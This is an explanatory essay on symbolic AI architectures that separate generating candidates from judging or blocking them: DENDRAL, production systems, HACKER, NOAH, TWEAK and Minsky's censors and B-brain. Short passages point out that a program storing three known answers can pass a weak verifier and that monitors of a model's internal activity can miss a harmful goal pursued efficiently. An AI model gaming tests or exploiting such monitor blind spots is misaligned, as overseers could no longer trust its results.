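# Lessons from symbolic AI architectures with explicit critics and censors

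## Separating the making of candidates from judging them

Symbolic artificial intelligence, which dominated the field from the 1950s into the 1980s, represents knowledge in explicit symbols, such as rules, logical formulas and graphs, and solves problems by manipulating them. Many symbolic programs had a *generator* that proposed candidate answers, plans or actions, and other parts that criticised the candidates, blocked some of them or chose among the rest. A *critic* inspects a candidate for a particular kind of fault and reports or repairs it, while a *censor* prevents a bad step from happening. The same division has come back in systems built around language models, where a model writes an answer and a separate program or a second model judges whether it is acceptable. Their builders again have to decide how much to forbid in advance and how much to leave to a final test.

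### Generate-and-test in DENDRAL

The simplest version of the idea is *generate-and-test*, in which one procedure produces possible solutions and another examines each one. DENDRAL, a family of programs that computer scientists and chemists at Stanford University began developing in 1965, applied it to a real problem in chemistry.

A chemical formula gives only the number of atoms of each kind. The eight carbons, sixteen hydrogens and one oxygen in C8H16O can be joined in hundreds of ways. To find out which arrangement a sample contains, a chemist can use a mass spectrometer, which bombards the molecules with electrons, breaks them up and sorts the charged fragments by mass. The resulting mass spectrum lists the fragment masses and their relative abundances. A catalogue of spectra may be enough to identify known compounds, but the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, one of DENDRAL's founders, was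 thinking of compounds that a probe might find on Mars and that no catalogue contained.

Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) explain in *DENDRAL* that the theory of mass spectrometry lets one calculate which bonds in a known structure are likely to break and what fragments will result, but not calculate a structure from its spectrum. The program therefore first used the data to narrow the range of possible structures, then proposed candidates and calculated the fragments each would produce.

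Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, in *HEURISTIC DENDRAL*, print the output of a 1968 version working on the spectrum of 4-octanone (C8H16O). That formula has 698 chemically stable structures with no rings. The preliminary stage looked for patterns of peaks that chemists associate with particular groups of atoms. High peaks at masses 43, 71 and 86, together with a peak of any height at 58, pointed to a three-carbon chain next to a carbon that carries the oxygen. The program put this group on a list of required pieces, GOODLIST, and put ten groups that the data ruled out on a list of forbidden ones, BADLIST. Within these constraints the generator found two structures. The tester, called the PREDICTOR, then computed a spectrum for each. It predicted a significant peak at mass 100 for the branched candidate, but the laboratory spectrum had no peak there, so the program rejected that candidate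 and printed the missing mass as its reason. The other candidate was 4-octanone, and all six significant peaks predicted for it were in the data.

The same version did worse on 3-octanone, a close relative. It generated three candidates, including the right one, but ranked a branched rival above it. Each candidate's score was the number of its significant predicted peaks that appeared in the laboratory spectrum. The PREDICTOR had forecast a peak at mass 72 for the rival and none there for the true structure, although the real sample produced a strong one. The error was in the theory used to test the candidates, not in how they were generated. A later version, which Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg describe in *On Generality and Problem Solving*, ranked the right structure first of four.

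With larger molecules, according to Feigenbaum and colleagues, the generator produced too many candidates and the test took too much computation. For the amino acid threonine, the bonding rules alone allow 1,758 structures. Rules about unstable molecules cut these to 238, a crude theory of fragmentation applied during generation cut them to 2, and the test ranked the right one first. Leucine, another amino acid, has roughly 10,000 possible structures. The generator still passed 288 of them to the test, which excluded 277, and the right answer tied for second place.

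As one remedy, the team tried running the PREDICTOR on every partial structure to eliminate bad branches early. This failed because the PREDICTOR was too slow to call so often, and its theory was strongest about the ends of a molecule, while the generator built outwards from the centre. Drawing more conclusions from the data before generation worked far better. One nitrogen compound with twenty carbon atoms has 14,715,813 possible structures. Constraints from its mass spectrum left 1,284,792. Adding data from a second instrument, which reveals how many methyl groups (a carbon with three hydrogens) a molecule contains, left only one. Lindsay and colleagues still defend keeping a final test, because some checks make sense only for a finished structure and others take too much computation to run on more than a short list.

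### Rules that compete to act

DENDRAL's programmers fixed the order of its main stages, but a *production system* does not fix the order of its steps in advance. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, describe its three components: a set of *production rules*, which are if-then rules that can be applied when their conditions match the current data; a store for that data, often called working memory; and an interpreter, which picks a matching rule, carries out its action and starts again. Each round is one cycle.

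A greenhouse controller, for example, might have three rules and a working memory that holds three facts: the soil is dry, the valve is closed and the water tank is low.

- Rule 1: if the soil is dry and the valve is closed, open the valve.
- Rule 2: if the valve is open and the tank is low, sound the alarm.
- Rule 3: if the tank is low, fill the tank.

Suppose the interpreter always takes the first matching rule on its list. The table shows two cycles with the rules in the order above, then two cycles from the same starting facts with Rule 3 moved to the top.

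| Order of rules | Cycle | Facts at the start | Rules that match | Rule that acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | soil dry, valve closed, tank low | 1 and 3 | 1: the valve opens |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | soil dry, valve open, tank low | 2 and 3 | 2: the alarm sounds |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | soil dry, valve closed, tank low | 3 and 1 | 3: the tank fills |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | soil dry, valve closed, tank full | 1 | 1: the valve opens |

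With one ordering the alarm sounds in the second cycle, but with the other it stays silent because the tank is full before the valve opens. Each rule is sensible by itself, but none specifies which should go first when two match. The interpreter makes that choice, which is known as conflict resolution. The choice also matters outside toy examples. Davis and King mention simulations of human memory, by the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell, in which programs that differed only in the order of two rules behaved very differently.

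### Four jobs

These examples contain four jobs that a single program can easily blur together: proposing, judging, blocking, and deciding what happens next.

Proposing means producing a candidate, as DENDRAL's structure generator did. Judging means examining a candidate and accepting, rejecting, scoring or commenting on it. In DENDRAL, the PREDICTOR and a scoring routine did this by comparing the PREDICTOR's spectra with the real spectrum.

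Blocking happens earlier, before a step takes effect. Each time DENDRAL's generator was about to attach an atom, it checked the growing structure against BADLIST, and if the new atom would complete a forbidden pattern, the generator had to choose something else. Where the two lists conflicted, BADLIST overrode GOODLIST. BADLIST contained the groups that a particular spectrum ruled out, plus twelve permanent patterns that the chemists considered too unstable to exist. One of the twelve was any bond between two oxygen atoms. Organic peroxides contain that bond, and some of them are ordinary industrial chemicals, so with this entry in force the program could not have identified one from any spectrum. A mistake of this kind is harder to notice than a mistake in judging, because the blocked structure never appears on the printout. The wrongly ranked 3-octanone was still listed in second place,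 where a chemist could see it.

The remaining job is to decide which rule or module acts next, whether to try again, and when to stop. In the greenhouse, the interpreter does this. DENDRAL also did a little of it. An initial switch selected the planning rules for one chemical family, and if the data then supported none of that family's structures, the program went back and guessed another family. When several rules or modules are ready to act, the procedure that chooses among them is called *arbitration*.

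### What designers gained by the separation

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A completed crossword takes a minute to check against its solution and perhaps an hour to fill in. DENDRAL's chemistry is an extreme case, since the only calculation available runs forward, from structure to spectrum. Checking can still take a lot of computation, as the attempt to test every partial structure showed.

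Separate parts also made faults easier to locate. When a predicted spectrum disagreed badly with a real one, Buchanan and colleagues looked for the functions or numerical settings in the PREDICTOR that had caused the error, and changed those without having to change the generator. After large errors on ketones, amines, ethers and alcohols, the team settled for adding special tests for those families and left the core theory alone, hoping to reunify it later.

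A chemist at DENDRAL's console could add a new group of atoms to the program's knowledge by answering questions about its structure and the peaks that indicate its presence or absence. Production systems went further in making knowledge easy to add. No rule calls another directly, so, as Davis and King point out, a programmer can add or delete one without editing the others. They also note that the behaviour of the whole system is hard to predict from reading the rules. In systems where order matters, the programmer must still find the right place for each new rule. Even in the greenhouse example, which has only three rules, moving one of them stops the alarm from sounding.

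DENDRAL never had a test that helped to repair the candidates it faulted. Lindsay and colleagues briefly explored using the difference between the predicted and observed spectra to guide changes to the structure. They could not find suitable changes, because a very small alteration to a molecule can transform its spectrum. The generator therefore had to keep producing alternatives without guidance from the test on what to change.

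### The pattern with a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. It responds to a written request by generating a reply piece by piece, which can take the form of an essay, a plan, a computer program or a mathematical proof.

In current generate-and-test systems, a language model proposes candidates and a separate judge evaluates them. The judge may be an ordinary program, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests, or a second language model. It accepts the candidate, rejects it or returns comments, which are added to the model's next prompt. LLM-Modulo, for example, uses a bank of external critics. An outer program usually decides how many attempts to allow. DENDRAL had no such comments. A language model can use a comment such as "step four uses a tool that step two put away" to write a new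 plan, though the new plan may be no better.

The generator has changed more than the judge. DENDRAL's was exhaustive: its designers proved that the underlying algorithm produces every possible structure exactly once. If it excluded a structure that a chemist had settled on, either the chemist's analysis or the stated constraints had to be wrong. A language model offers no such guarantee, so a hundred failed attempts do not show that a problem has no solution. Lindsay and colleagues briefly considered generating English sentences as a source of hypotheses, but saw little hope in it. There are far too many sentences of fifty words or fewer, and the answer might need fifty-one. The obvious methods also followed only grammar, while the information that could narrow the search concerned meaning. Language models have largely removed this second difficulty, but the space of sentences is as large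 as ever and no model searches all of it.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A *verifier* is a component that decides whether a candidate meets a stated condition. A *sound* verifier never accepts a candidate that violates the condition, and a *complete* verifier never rejects one that meets it.

Let the condition be that a whole number is divisible by 4. A verifier that accepts only multiples of 8 is sound, since every multiple of 8 is also a multiple of 4, but it is incomplete, because it rejects 12. A verifier that accepts every even number is complete and unsound: it never turns away a multiple of 4, and it lets 6 through. Dividing by 4 and looking at the remainder gives a verifier that is both. (When Lindsay and colleagues call DENDRAL's generator complete they mean something else, that it leaves out no possible structure.)

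For a chemist, the correct candidate is the molecule in the sample. By that standard, DENDRAL's checks were neither sound nor complete. They let wrong structures survive alongside 3-octanone, and Feigenbaum and colleagues report that an earlier version had excluded the right structure for two other ketones. A second language model used as a judge can also make both kinds of error, and separating the judge from the generator does not in itself limit how often.

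Soundness also depends on the stated condition. Suppose a language model writes a program to sort lists, and the verifier checks its output on three lists. The verifier is sound for the condition "sorts these three lists" but not for "sorts every list", which is presumably what the user wanted, because a program that merely stores the three correct answers will pass.

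## Critics that repair plans: HACKER and NOAH

When one of DENDRAL's candidate molecules failed its test, the failure gave little indication of how to change the molecule. Plans are often easier to repair. If a plan to open a trapdoor fails because a crate is standing on it, the plan clearly needs a step that moves the crate before the trapdoor is opened. In the early 1970s, researchers in planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions to reach a goal, began to write critics that repaired faulty plans instead of only rejecting them.

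They tried out many of their ideas in the *blocks world*, a simulated table with a few blocks and a hand that moves one block at a time. The hand cannot lift a block with another on top, and it can put one block on another only where there is room.

### How HACKER debugged its own programs

Gerald Sussman built HACKER at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a model of how people acquire a skill. Its plans were small computer programs. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) explains that HACKER kept them in an "Answer Library", indexed by the type of problem each one solved. Given a new problem, HACKER looked there for a suitable procedure. If it found none, it wrote one from facts about blocks and general knowledge of programming. Critics compared the draft with types of bug that HACKER had met before. HACKER then ran the program in simulation. If the run failed,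 it classified the bug, patched the program and stored the lesson as a new critic.

An early account, Sussman's *Progress Report -- Teaching of Procedures* (1973), describes how HACKER handled a simple case. Blocks A and B are on the table, C is on top of A, and the goal is to get A onto B. HACKER's library held one procedure for stacking, which called a basic operation named PUTON. A comment attached to the call listed PUTON's prerequisites, which were a clear top on the block to be moved and space on the block beneath. HACKER ran the procedure, and PUTON stopped with an error message that C was on A. HACKER then checked the prerequisites in the comment and found that A did not have a clear top. Cohen (1982), in *Planning and Problem Solving*, identifies this type of bug as "prerequisite missing" and gives the standard patch, which is to insert code that achieves the prerequisite before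 the step that depends on it.

HACKER had no procedure for clearing a block, so it wrote one. Its facts defined a clear block as one with nothing on it, and a stock programming trick turned "there is nothing on it" into a loop that takes each thing on the block and puts it somewhere else. Putting C somewhere else was a stacking problem, so the loop called the original procedure, which moved C to the table. The new routine could also clear a block with a tower on it, although the failure had involved only a single block. Sussman hoped that about fifty such tricks would cover almost all knowledge of programming.

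A different kind of bug arises when two subgoals interfere. Suppose that blocks A, B and C are all on the table and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. HACKER's draft put A on B first. HACKER marked the result of each subgoal as *protected* as soon as its code achieved it, and any later step that would undo a protected result caused an error. To put B on C, the hand had to clear B by taking A off, so the run stopped with a protection violation. HACKER then searched back through the chain of calls for a choice that could have gone differently. Moving A to another place would not have helped, because the protection covered A's position on B, and neither would checking for space on C before clearing B. The only remaining choice was the order of the two subgoals, so HACKER swapped them.

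Sussman called this bug "prerequisite clobbers brother goal" because preparing for one subgoal destroys another. In January 1973 the debugging knowledge was written down but not yet programmed, and the thesis followed in August. The finished HACKER in effect learned to build towers from the bottom up by generalising the bug into a critic, which checked later draft plans for the same pattern and reordered them before they ran.

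HACKER could also improve a patch that worked but wasted a move. In another of Sussman's examples, the goal is to have A and B side by side on C. HACKER put A in the middle of C, found no space for B, and patched the program to push A to the edge. The patched program succeeded, but HACKER also kept a record of moves and investigated when an object moved twice in a row. It then edited the first move so that A went straight to the edge.

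Miller (1975), in *The Evolution of Procedural Knowledge*, a thesis proposal from the same laboratory, asked whether one could go on adding critics until there was one for every known bug, and run them all on each new program. Miller doubted it. One of the proposal's examples is a subroutine that relies on a variable set by the program that calls it. Years later somebody inserts an intermediate routine that happens to use the same name for something else, and the subroutine starts to read the wrong value. A critic could catch this, but many such bugs are so rare, and the tests for them so expensive, that it is cheaper to wait for the error. Miller allowed that the balance might be different for a hospital monitor or an air-traffic controller. (Researchers later measured this cost in programs that learned rules from failed searches.)

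### The Sussman anomaly

HACKER's best-known failure, the *Sussman anomaly*, involves only three blocks. Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, credits the problem to Allen Brown. At the start, C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is again to have A on B and B on C. Three moves are enough to reach it: put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

Suppose the planner begins with the subgoal "A on B". It moves C to the table and puts A on B. To put B on C, it must then take A off B, which undoes the first subgoal. Suppose it begins with "B on C" instead. Both blocks are clear, so it can put B on C in one move, but C is still on A. To free A so that it can go on B, the planner must take B off C, which again undoes the subgoal it has just achieved.

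HACKER's experience with towers led it to begin with "B on C". This caused a protection violation, and so did the other order. According to Cohen, HACKER could proceed only by permitting the violation and achieving the damaged subgoal again later. The resulting five-move plan puts B on C, takes B off, takes C off A, puts B back on C and puts A on B.

The three-move plan interleaves the two subgoals. It clears A, which is part of getting A onto B, then puts B on C, and then puts A on B. HACKER could swap whole subgoals but could not move a single step of one subgoal ahead of the other. Sussman had deliberately assumed that subgoals are independent and that a planner can achieve them one after another in any order. The assumption is often false, but it saves a lot of work. Ten subgoals can be ordered in more than three million ways, so it makes sense to try one order and repair the plan if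 it fails.

Austin Tate's INTERPLAN, written at the University of Edinburgh in 1974, kept the assumption but could make more kinds of repairs. It first tried the same swaps as HACKER. When they failed, it moved the step that had caused the trouble, clearing A, to the front of the plan, which produced the three-move solution. Cohen points out that the program had to achieve all the affected goals again after each reordering, which becomes very inefficient when many goals interfere.

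### NOAH's procedural net

Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, proposed that a planner should leave the order of steps open until it has a reason to choose one, even though people usually carry out plans one step at a time. Sacerdoti's program NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies), developed at SRI International, therefore represented a plan as a *partial ordering*, in which some steps must come before others and the rest may come in any order.

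Sacerdoti's longer report, *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* (1975), describes NOAH's practical purpose, which was to store expertise about a task and pass it on to a person doing the work. Because NOAH kept its plan at several levels of detail, it could tell a trained engineer to bolt a bracket to a frame and give a novice the separate steps.

NOAH stored all these levels in a *procedural net*. The top level is a single node containing the goal. Each level below it contains the same plan in more detail, with links between steps only where the order matters. A node also lists the facts its action makes true and those it makes false. For instance, putting A on B makes "A is on B" true and "B is clear" false.

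NOAH worked in a loop. It expanded each node on the lowest level into more detailed steps, ran its critics over the new level, made the changes they called for, and then expanded again, until only basic operations remained. To help the critics find interference, it compiled a table of every fact that more than one node on the level made true or false. Each critic looked for one kind of fault, as the external critics in LLM-Modulo do with a language model's plans, and most had only one way of correcting it. Cohen describes three:

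- *Resolve Conflicts* looks for an action on one branch that would remove a precondition of an action on a parallel branch, and puts the two in a safe order.
- *Eliminate Redundant Preconditions* removes a step that appears twice when the plan needs it only once.
- *Use Existing Objects* replaces a placeholder, such as "somewhere to put C", with an actual object once there is a clear choice.

The next table follows these critics through the Sussman anomaly.

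| Level | Steps after expansion | Changes by the critics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get A on B and B on C | None |
| 2 | Get A on B; get B on C, in either order | None |
| 3 | Clear A and B, then put A on B; clear B and C, then put B on C | "Put A on B" goes after "put B on C"; one of the two "clear B" steps disappears |
| 4 | "Clear A" becomes "clear C, then put C on Object1" | "Put C on Object1" goes before "put B on C"; one of the two "clear C" steps disappears |

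The first conflict appears at level 3. Putting A on B makes "B is clear" false, but B must be clear before it can be put on C. Resolve Conflicts therefore puts A's move last. B and C are clear at the start, so "clear A" is the only step left to expand.

To clear A, the hand has to move C, but the plan does not yet specify where, so NOAH uses the placeholder Object1 for the destination. A second conflict now appears, because C must be clear before the hand can move it, and putting B on C would cover it. Resolve Conflicts puts C's move before B's. The table can serve as Object1, so the final order is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. HACKER had reached its five-move plan by choosing an order and then running into problems. NOAH ordered steps only when a conflict required it, and in this problem it never had to undo an ordering.

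### Repairs that NOAH could not reconsider

NOAH had almost no ability to undo a decision about the order of steps. For example, a delivery plan might have a step that unlocks a door, a later step that carries a table through it, and a third step, on a parallel branch, that locks the door. The locking step can safely come before the unlocking or after the carrying, but not between them. Which is better depends on the rest of the plan. If an alarm test requires a locked door and has to finish before the table arrives, the locking must come first.

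NOAH always made this kind of choice the same way and kept no record of the alternative. *Generating Project Networks* (Tate, 1977) notes that NOAH therefore could not do some simple block-moving tasks. NOAH also committed itself when it chose among methods of expanding a goal and when it merged two steps into one. In each case, a sensible local repair could rule out every solution to the whole problem, and the program could not detect this and go back to the choice.

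Tate's own planner, NONLIN, kept the partial ordering but made these decisions reversible. For every condition in a plan, it recorded which step made the condition true and which later step needed it. In a house-building plan, for example, the scaffolding might go up at step 4 and have to stay up until step 6. If another step would take it down in between, NONLIN could put that step before step 4 or after step 6. It tried one option and stored the other as a *choice point*. If the plan later failed, it could return to the stored option, a method called *backtracking*.

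Backtracking removed the dead ends but required more search. Tate reports that an unsuitable early choice could lead to a long search, because many later decisions might depend on it. Lesley Daniel, who worked on the same project, added a record of how decisions depended on one another, so that NONLIN could undo only the parts of a plan affected by a failure. The program still could not handle a complete plan for overhauling an electricity turbine. *The Less Obvious Side of NONLIN* (Tate, 1983) reports that the user had to decide during planning whether to include some of the smaller jobs.

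NOAH's critics also treated every effect of an action as important, even if no later step depended on it, so they reordered plans to resolve harmless conflicts. As Tate explains in the 1983 paper, this prevented NOAH from solving many problems that had solutions, especially when a realistic description gave each action many effects. David Wilkins's later planner SIPE checked only the main purpose of each part of a plan, which Tate thought was probably too narrow.

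NOAH could also miss real conflicts. To find out whether a fact held at some point in a plan, it traced the steps leading up to that point but ignored actions on parallel branches that might interfere. Its critics were therefore neither sound nor complete in evaluating plans.

In a passage Chapman quotes, Sacerdoti acknowledged that NOAH's basic operations "were developed in an ad hoc fashion" and that nobody had tried to justify them or to show that they covered every possible change to a plan. Chapman had set out only to copy NOAH for another project. After four readings of Sacerdoti's report and three misconceived versions, Chapman had a planner that worked but did not know why it did.

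### TWEAK and a proved criterion

Chapman responded with TWEAK, a planner simple enough to prove theorems about, which he described in a 1985 master's thesis and a 1987 journal article. TWEAK replaces NOAH's collection of critics with a single test for whether a fact will hold at a given point in an unfinished plan.

An unfinished plan stands for all the complete plans that one could make from it by settling the order of its steps and choosing the objects they use. A fact is *necessarily* true at some point if it is true there in every one of those completions, and *possibly* true if it is true in at least one. Checking the completions one by one is impractical, since their number grows exponentially with the size of the plan. Chapman proved that a fact *p* is necessarily true at a point *s* exactly when two conditions hold:

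1. The initial state, or a step that certainly comes before *s*, certainly makes *p* true.
2. For every step that might come before *s* and might make *p* false, another step certainly comes between that step and *s*, and makes *p* true again in every case where the earlier step made it false.

Chapman calls a step that threatens the fact a *clobberer* and one that restores it a *white knight*. White knights are needed because a plan can be safe even when no one knows which step makes it safe. Suppose a plan clears block A, puts something on block *x*, and then clears *x*, with the choice of *x* still open. A will be clear at the end whichever block is chosen. If *x* is A, the last step clears A again, and if *x* is another block, A stays clear after the first step.

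With *n* steps, the test considers at most about *n*³ combinations of a step that establishes the fact, a clobberer and a white knight, so its running time is polynomial in the size of the plan. Other researchers later found that Chapman's companion test for *possible* truth was wrong, but TWEAK depends on the test for necessary truth, which is correct.

The two conditions also yield a list of repairs. If a fact does not necessarily hold where the plan needs it, TWEAK can find or add a step that makes it true. It can deal with a clobberer by placing it after the point where the fact is needed, by choosing objects so that it affects a different fact, or by placing a white knight after it. Because the conditions are exact, the list includes every way of achieving a goal except removing a step, and Chapman shows that removal is never the only solution. NOAH's conflict critic is one of the repairs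 on the list. On the Sussman anomaly, TWEAK moves "put A on B" after "put B on C", adds a step that puts C on the table, places that step before "put B on C", and arrives at NOAH's plan.

Whether a repair creates a new fault can also be determined exactly. Adding an ordering or choosing an object only rules out possible completions, so whatever was true in all of them remains true. Adding a step is riskier, because the new step has its own preconditions and may undo something already achieved. TWEAK therefore prefers the safer repairs. It stops only when every goal and every precondition in the plan is necessarily true.

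Chapman's main theorem states that any plan TWEAK returns solves the problem, and that if TWEAK reports failure or runs for ever, no solution exists. But a user cannot tell a run that will never end from one that needs another hour. A better program could not remove this difficulty completely, because planning of this kind is undecidable, which means that no program can always determine whether a solution exists. There is also no upper limit on the time that a solvable problem may take. Chapman proves both results by showing how to write any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as a planning problem for TWEAK. However, the proof relies on an infinite initial state, and the encoded problems require no backtracking and are hard only because their shortest plans can be arbitrarily long.

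In ordinary use, the search is the more immediate problem. TWEAK explores repairs breadth-first, trying all the short sequences of changes before any longer ones, and Chapman considered this too much computation for general use. The guarantee also covers only the actions as the user has described them. Each description must list every change the action makes, with no indirect effects and no uncertainty about the outcome. Tipping a tray cannot be described this way, because what moves depends on what earlier steps have put on the tray. Chapman thought most real domains were impossible to represent in this form. Allowing effects that depend on the situation makes the test of whether a fact will hold NP-hard, so every known method can take exponential time on some plans.

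## Minsky's theory of censors and suppressors

Chapman doubted that anyone could describe most real domains exactly enough for TWEAK. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the laboratory where Sussman wrote HACKER, had already argued more broadly, in *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (1980), that common-sense logic is unreliable and that nobody can repair it, so each person has to learn which steps to avoid. He proposed that the mind does this with *censors*, mechanisms that each prevent a particular kind of mistake, and that a person may collect millions of them.

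### Forbidden wishes and faulty logic

The word "censor" comes from Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. His 1905 book on jokes described unconscious censors that keep forbidden wishes, mainly sexual and aggressive ones, out of a person's thoughts. In his account, a joke gets a wish past the censor by giving it an innocent surface meaning, and the listener laughs.

Freud's theory of jokes worked less well for nonsense. In one of his examples, a man orders a cake, exchanges it for a glass of liqueur, drinks it and leaves without paying. He explains that he owes nothing for the liqueur because he gave the cake for it, and nothing for the cake because he did not eat it. Minsky proposed that the mind forbids bad reasoning much as it forbids bad wishes. Each listener has to work out what is wrong with the customer's argument and find a way to avoid the same confusion in future.

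Another of Minsky's examples is a puzzle he thought every child must meet. Ten is almost eleven, eleven is almost twelve, and so on up to a hundred, so ten must be almost a hundred. The rule behind this (if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C) is useful for a step or two but gives absurd results after ninety, with no exact point at which it fails. Dropping the rule would also lose its sensible conclusions. Minsky thought people keep it and learn separately not to apply it too many times in one argument.

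In *Exceptions to Logic*, a chapter of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky points out that facts have exceptions too. For example, "birds can fly" is false of a bird in a small cage. Ordinary reasoning is safe only within what he calls "islands of consistency", and people have to learn their boundaries.

Minsky added censors instead of correcting the reasoning itself because a correction could cause new mistakes. Suppose a mind deals with new situations by finding the closest match in memory, and one match turns out badly. Changing the matching method to avoid that case would probably make it worse at many others, so it is better to leave the method alone and block the one bad result. A child likewise has to learn not to grab a sibling's toy, but would be helpless if it learned never to take anything it wanted. In *From Pain to Suffering*, a draft chapter of a later book, Minsky (2005) compares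 this to programmers leaving old code untouched because any correction may introduce new bugs.

### Stopping an idea or preventing it

The 1980 essay describes two types of censor, and *The Society of Mind* gives them different names. According to the chapter *Suppressors*, a *suppressor* waits until a bad idea has occurred and then prevents the action, so the person has to think of something else. A *censor* recognises the states of mind that usually come before the idea and intervenes early enough that the idea never occurs. Minsky sums up the suppressor as "Stop thinking that!" and the censor as "Don't even begin to think that!"

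In Minsky's theory, a censor blocks a forbidden idea by recognising a *precursor*, a state that has led to the idea before. It therefore does not have to watch for the idea itself, which sounds as impossible as obeying an order not to think about a monkey. Similarly, someone who has heard a joke can recognise it from the opening line.

To learn precursors, a censor needs a short-term memory, which holds the last few states, and a long-term memory. When a mistake happens, the censor copies the state that came just before it from short-term to long-term memory. The next time that state occurs, the censor blocks the step that led to the mistake and leaves the other steps open. If every available step is bad, the censor has to intervene earlier, so its short-term memory must reach further back.

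The Sussman anomaly illustrates the difference between suppressors and censors, although Minsky does not use it this way. HACKER put B on C while C was still on A, and then had to take B off again. Its protection mechanism worked like a suppressor, since it raised an error only when the program was about to undo its own work. By then B was the only block the hand could lift, so the program had no other move. A censor that had learned from this failure would block "put B on C" whenever C was still on A. The program could then move C to the table, which is the right first move.

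### The cost of acting early

A suppressor causes delay, because nothing can happen until the mind finds an alternative. A censor avoids the delay by redirecting thought while alternatives are still open. But as the chapter *Censors* explains, the earlier a censor acts, the more ways there are to reach the unwanted state, and it must learn to recognise all of them. Minsky concluded that the memory required grows exponentially.

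Minsky gave no figures, so the numbers here are invented. If each state can be reached from *b* others, a censor that acts *d* steps before the mistake may have to recognise up to *b*<sup>*d*</sup> states. When *b* is 5, that means up to 5 states at one step back, 25 at two, 125 at three and 625 at four.

These numbers are upper limits, because different routes often pass through the same states. Three blocks on a table can form only 13 arrangements, so a censor for that world would never need to store more than 13, but ten blocks can form nearly 59 million.

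A censor could save memory by storing a general pattern, such as "C is on A", instead of complete states. But a general pattern also matches harmless situations, so the censor may cause a *false block*, stopping something that would have done no damage. Acting earlier also increases this risk, because four steps before a mistake, the same move may lead to many other outcomes, most of them good.

Minsky still thought prevention was worthwhile. In *Negative Expertise* (1994), he argued that much of what experts know is what not to do, whereas the expert systems of the time contained almost only positive rules. For example, jumping out of the window doesn't even occur to someone who wants to leave a room. Minsky contrasted this with generate-and-test, in which a program produces options and then rejects the bad ones. He suggested that a program should build its learned prohibitions into the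 generator in advance, because checking them during the search takes time. DENDRAL's chemists had found the same advantage when they drew more conclusions from the data before generating any structures.

However, censors cannot solve a hard problem by themselves. Minsky acknowledged that "one also needs some positive plan." Suppose the blocks program has a second censor, which forbids putting A on B until B is on C. Together, the two censors prevent both orderings that caused HACKER to fail, but the program could still move C back and forth between A and the table forever.

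### The A-brain and the B-brain

Any method that searches for an answer can go round in circles, not just one that works with blocks, as Singh (2003) points out in *Examining the Society of Mind*. Minsky proposed catching such faults by dividing the mind in two. The *A-brain* receives signals from the senses and acts on the outside world. The *B-brain* is connected only to the A-brain. Its inputs come from inside the A-brain, and its outputs go back into it.

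Minsky listed some rules that B might follow, first in the chapter *B-Brains* and then at greater length in the 1994 article:

- When A keeps doing the same thing, interrupt it and have it change its approach.
- When A is lost in details, move it to a broader view of the problem.
- When A's efforts are making matters worse, shut it off and let another part of the mind take over.
- When A has asked "why" more than three times running, hand the problem to another part.

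B can apply the first rule without knowing what A is thinking about. While the blocks program moves C back and forth, its internal state repeats every two moves, and B could detect this even with no concept of a block. Minsky compared B to a management consultant, who can assess how clients work without knowing all the details of their profession.

This ignorance also causes false alarms. When A adds a long column of numbers, it repeats the same operation, and B may interrupt because A seems to be stuck in a loop. Minsky suggested that a person might experience this as boredom.

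B would miss other faults entirely. Suppose A plans a drive with a map that shows a bridge, but a flood destroyed the bridge last week. The planning is quick and orderly, and A never repeats itself. Everything inside A is exactly as it would be if the bridge were still standing, so B has no reason to interfere. B could also miss a harmful goal if it checked only for confusion and A pursued the goal efficiently. Minsky allowed for a C-brain that watches B, but C couldn't observe the bridge either. Monitors that read a language model's internal activity have the same problem when an error leaves no trace there.

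Some of the rules require more knowledge than B has. To decide whether A is making things worse, B needs a measure of progress, and repetition is only a rough one. Minsky also warned that the whole system might become unstable if A and B watched each other too closely.

### Censors that have to be switched off

Minsky thought a mind should not keep all its censors active all the time. A long-range plan starts as a rough sketch, and most sketches have obvious faults. With too many censors active, a person would avoid any strategy that was not certain to succeed and would abandon each sketch before developing it. The 2005 draft describes experts who know so many ways for a project to fail that they can hardly explore a new idea.

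The draft suggests a remedy, which Minsky thought people might often use without noticing. They first switch most of their critics off and collect possible ideas, then switch many of them on and examine the ideas sceptically. Finally they choose one and pursue it until a critic objects that they have stopped making progress. (Minsky's later Critic-Selector model gives critics a larger part in choosing how to think.)

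This remedy assumes that something can determine which censors to silence and when. A mind can safely silence a censor against wasted moves while sketching a plan, but a censor that keeps a hand out of a flame should stay on whenever the hand can move. Minsky's texts give no general method for telling such cases apart.

Censors are also hard to study, because a successful one leaves no behaviour to observe. If a man walks past an open window, an observer cannot tell whether a censor kept him from thinking of jumping or the thought was never likely to occur. Introspection does not help, since people notice what they think more easily than what they do not. The 1994 article credits the psychologist Neil Agnew with pointing out that this is a problem for engineers who build expert systems by interviewing experts. The experts cannot report prohibitions they are unaware of following. Outsiders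 may sometimes infer these prohibitions from what an expert avoids or forgets, or from a sudden loss of temper.

### The evidence for the theory

Minsky presented all this as conjecture. In a note to the 1980 essay, he proposed a first test: finding out on a computer whether a fragment of the theory could work as part of a system with mind-like behaviour. Success would not show that human minds work the same way, but he thought that question hardly worth investigating until a theory had shown signs of passing the first test.

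Singh reported in 2003 that few people had tried to implement much of Minsky's theory, partly because *The Society of Mind* scatters its mechanisms through the text. By then, Soar, a rival general theory of the mind from Allen Newell and colleagues, had been implemented in a series of working programs. Patrick Winston wrote programs with parts called censors, but these blocked individual rules when an exception held. Minsky therefore had no measurements of how fast a censor's memory grows or how often it blocks something it shouldn't.

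Much of Minsky's evidence came from humour. He suggested that a joke becomes less funny with repetition because a censor has learned to recognise it. People do not tire of jokes about sex in the same way, which seems to contradict this. Minsky replied that the censors for sex might learn more slowly. But if censors for different subjects can learn at different speeds, the theory can fit almost any pattern of laughter.

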